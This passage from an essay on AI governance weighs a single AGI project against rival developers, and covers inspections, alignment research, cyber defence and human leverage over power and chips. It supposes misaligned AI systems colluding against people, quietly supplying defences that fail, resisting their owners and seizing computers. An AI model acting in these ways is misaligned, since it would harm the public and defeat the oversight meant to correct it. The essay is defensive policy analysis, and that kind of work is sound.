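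Deliberately adding AGI developers looks unwise while it is so uncertain whether rivalry would save people. It could become more reasonable if alignment research stalled, restraint collapsed and experiments showed that misaligned systems reliably expose each other. This doesn't mean that governments should merge every developer into a single project. They can refuse to create a world-dominating power without subsidising extra competitors, and if they build a national project, they can require independent scrutiny of it.

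Creating rivals is also hard to reverse. A government can stop funding a new developer, but it can't easily take back what the developer's researchers know or recover a model that has spread abroad. A single project can become irreversible too, once its system is strong enough to resist its owners. Governments unsure whether rivals or a single project would be more dangerous have a reason to delay creating either.

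### Why transparency can prevent a war or cause one

Some measures can help or do harm, depending on the conditions. Suppose A and B each hold 50 of 100 units of land. The winner of a war would take everything, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. If they can't make a binding deal, a side attacks when it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%, because attacking is then worth more than the 50 units it already has.

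| What the two sides believe | They can't make binding deals | They can make binding deals |
|---|---|---|
| Their strengths are secret, and both think the odds are even | Peace | Peace |
| Their strengths are secret, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning | War | War |
| Inspectors show that A has an 80% chance of winning | A attacks | Peace, with 70 to 90 units for A |

If both sides were overconfident, inspections could prevent a war by showing them what a fair bargain would be, but only if they could trust each other to keep it. If both had been cautious because they thought the odds were even, and they couldn't make binding deals, A would learn from the same inspections that it could safely attack.

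Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count uncertainty about rivals' capabilities among the measures they trust most. The table suggests that this uncertainty is useful mainly when AI systems can't bargain and aren't overconfident. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will meet those conditions, so a government can't be sure whether publishing the systems' capabilities would make war more or less likely.

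The possibility of collusion makes the choice harder, because inspections prevent war most reliably when the AI systems can make binding deals, and systems that can do so may also be best able to conspire against people. A government could have inspectors report only to human officials. This would help the officials plan their defences without directly informing the AI systems, but it would fail if they relied on the systems to read the reports.

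### Measures that help with one power or several

Better alignment research would help whether the future holds a single AI power or many rivals. If each system's chance of being aligned rose from 10% to 20%, a single power would be twice as likely to be safe. With ten independent systems, the chance of at least one ally would rise from 65% to 89%, and the chance of at least three from 7% to 32%. Doubling the number of systems would not help people if one power eventually defeated the rest.

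Stronger cyber defence is also useful however many AI powers there are. It would make it harder for one misaligned system to seize computers around the world, or for several to damage hospitals or power stations while attacking each other. One way to strengthen it is to repair software flaws automatically, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the seL4 microkernel as an example of what to build on. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what the other parts can do. seL4 gives each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one can't automatically control the rest. Its designers have proved mathematically that this separation works, and vehicles protected by it withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The post also suggests requiring the National Security Agency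 to responsibly disclose flaws it knows about in American companies' products, and paying AI systems to find others.

An objection in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* applies to all such plans. If the best AI systems have secretly allied against people, they could supply defences that don't work, or fail to build the ones that matter. Building defences before AI systems are capable of this would therefore help. Later, people could require mathematical proofs for important software. A small, well-tested program can check a proof even if nobody trusts the AI system that wrote it. However, the proof covers only the properties people thought to ask for, and it can't show that the hardware is safe.

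Defences can also affect whether future AI systems become rivals or a single power. Protections that stop a misaligned system from taking over may also stop an aligned system from disabling its misaligned rivals. Developers should be able to shut down their own systems even when outsiders can't break into them.

Checks and balances are useful within a single project as well as between several. A developer can give each copy of its AI system access only to the files and machines it needs, and require separate teams to approve dangerous actions. According to ForkLog, Buterin thinks any serious project should plan how to prevent power from concentrating within it, as well as how to fund itself. His example is Lido, a service that controlled 24% of the currency staked to secure Ethereum. He didn't consider it a threat to the network because its users share control and many independent operators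 run it. An AI project could similarly divide control over its data centres, though independent operators would offer less protection if they all relied on the same misaligned system for advice.

People also need to keep some leverage over AI systems. In Mohseni's model, they have leverage if they supply something the systems need or can seriously harm the systems' interests. Governments could keep people in charge of electricity supplies and chip factories, and regularly test whether staff can cut off a data centre's electricity without help from its AI systems. These controls would be useful against a single AI power and could give people something to bargain with among several. They would become less useful if AI systems acquired their own power stations and factories, so governments would have to decide whether to allow that while the systems still needed permission.
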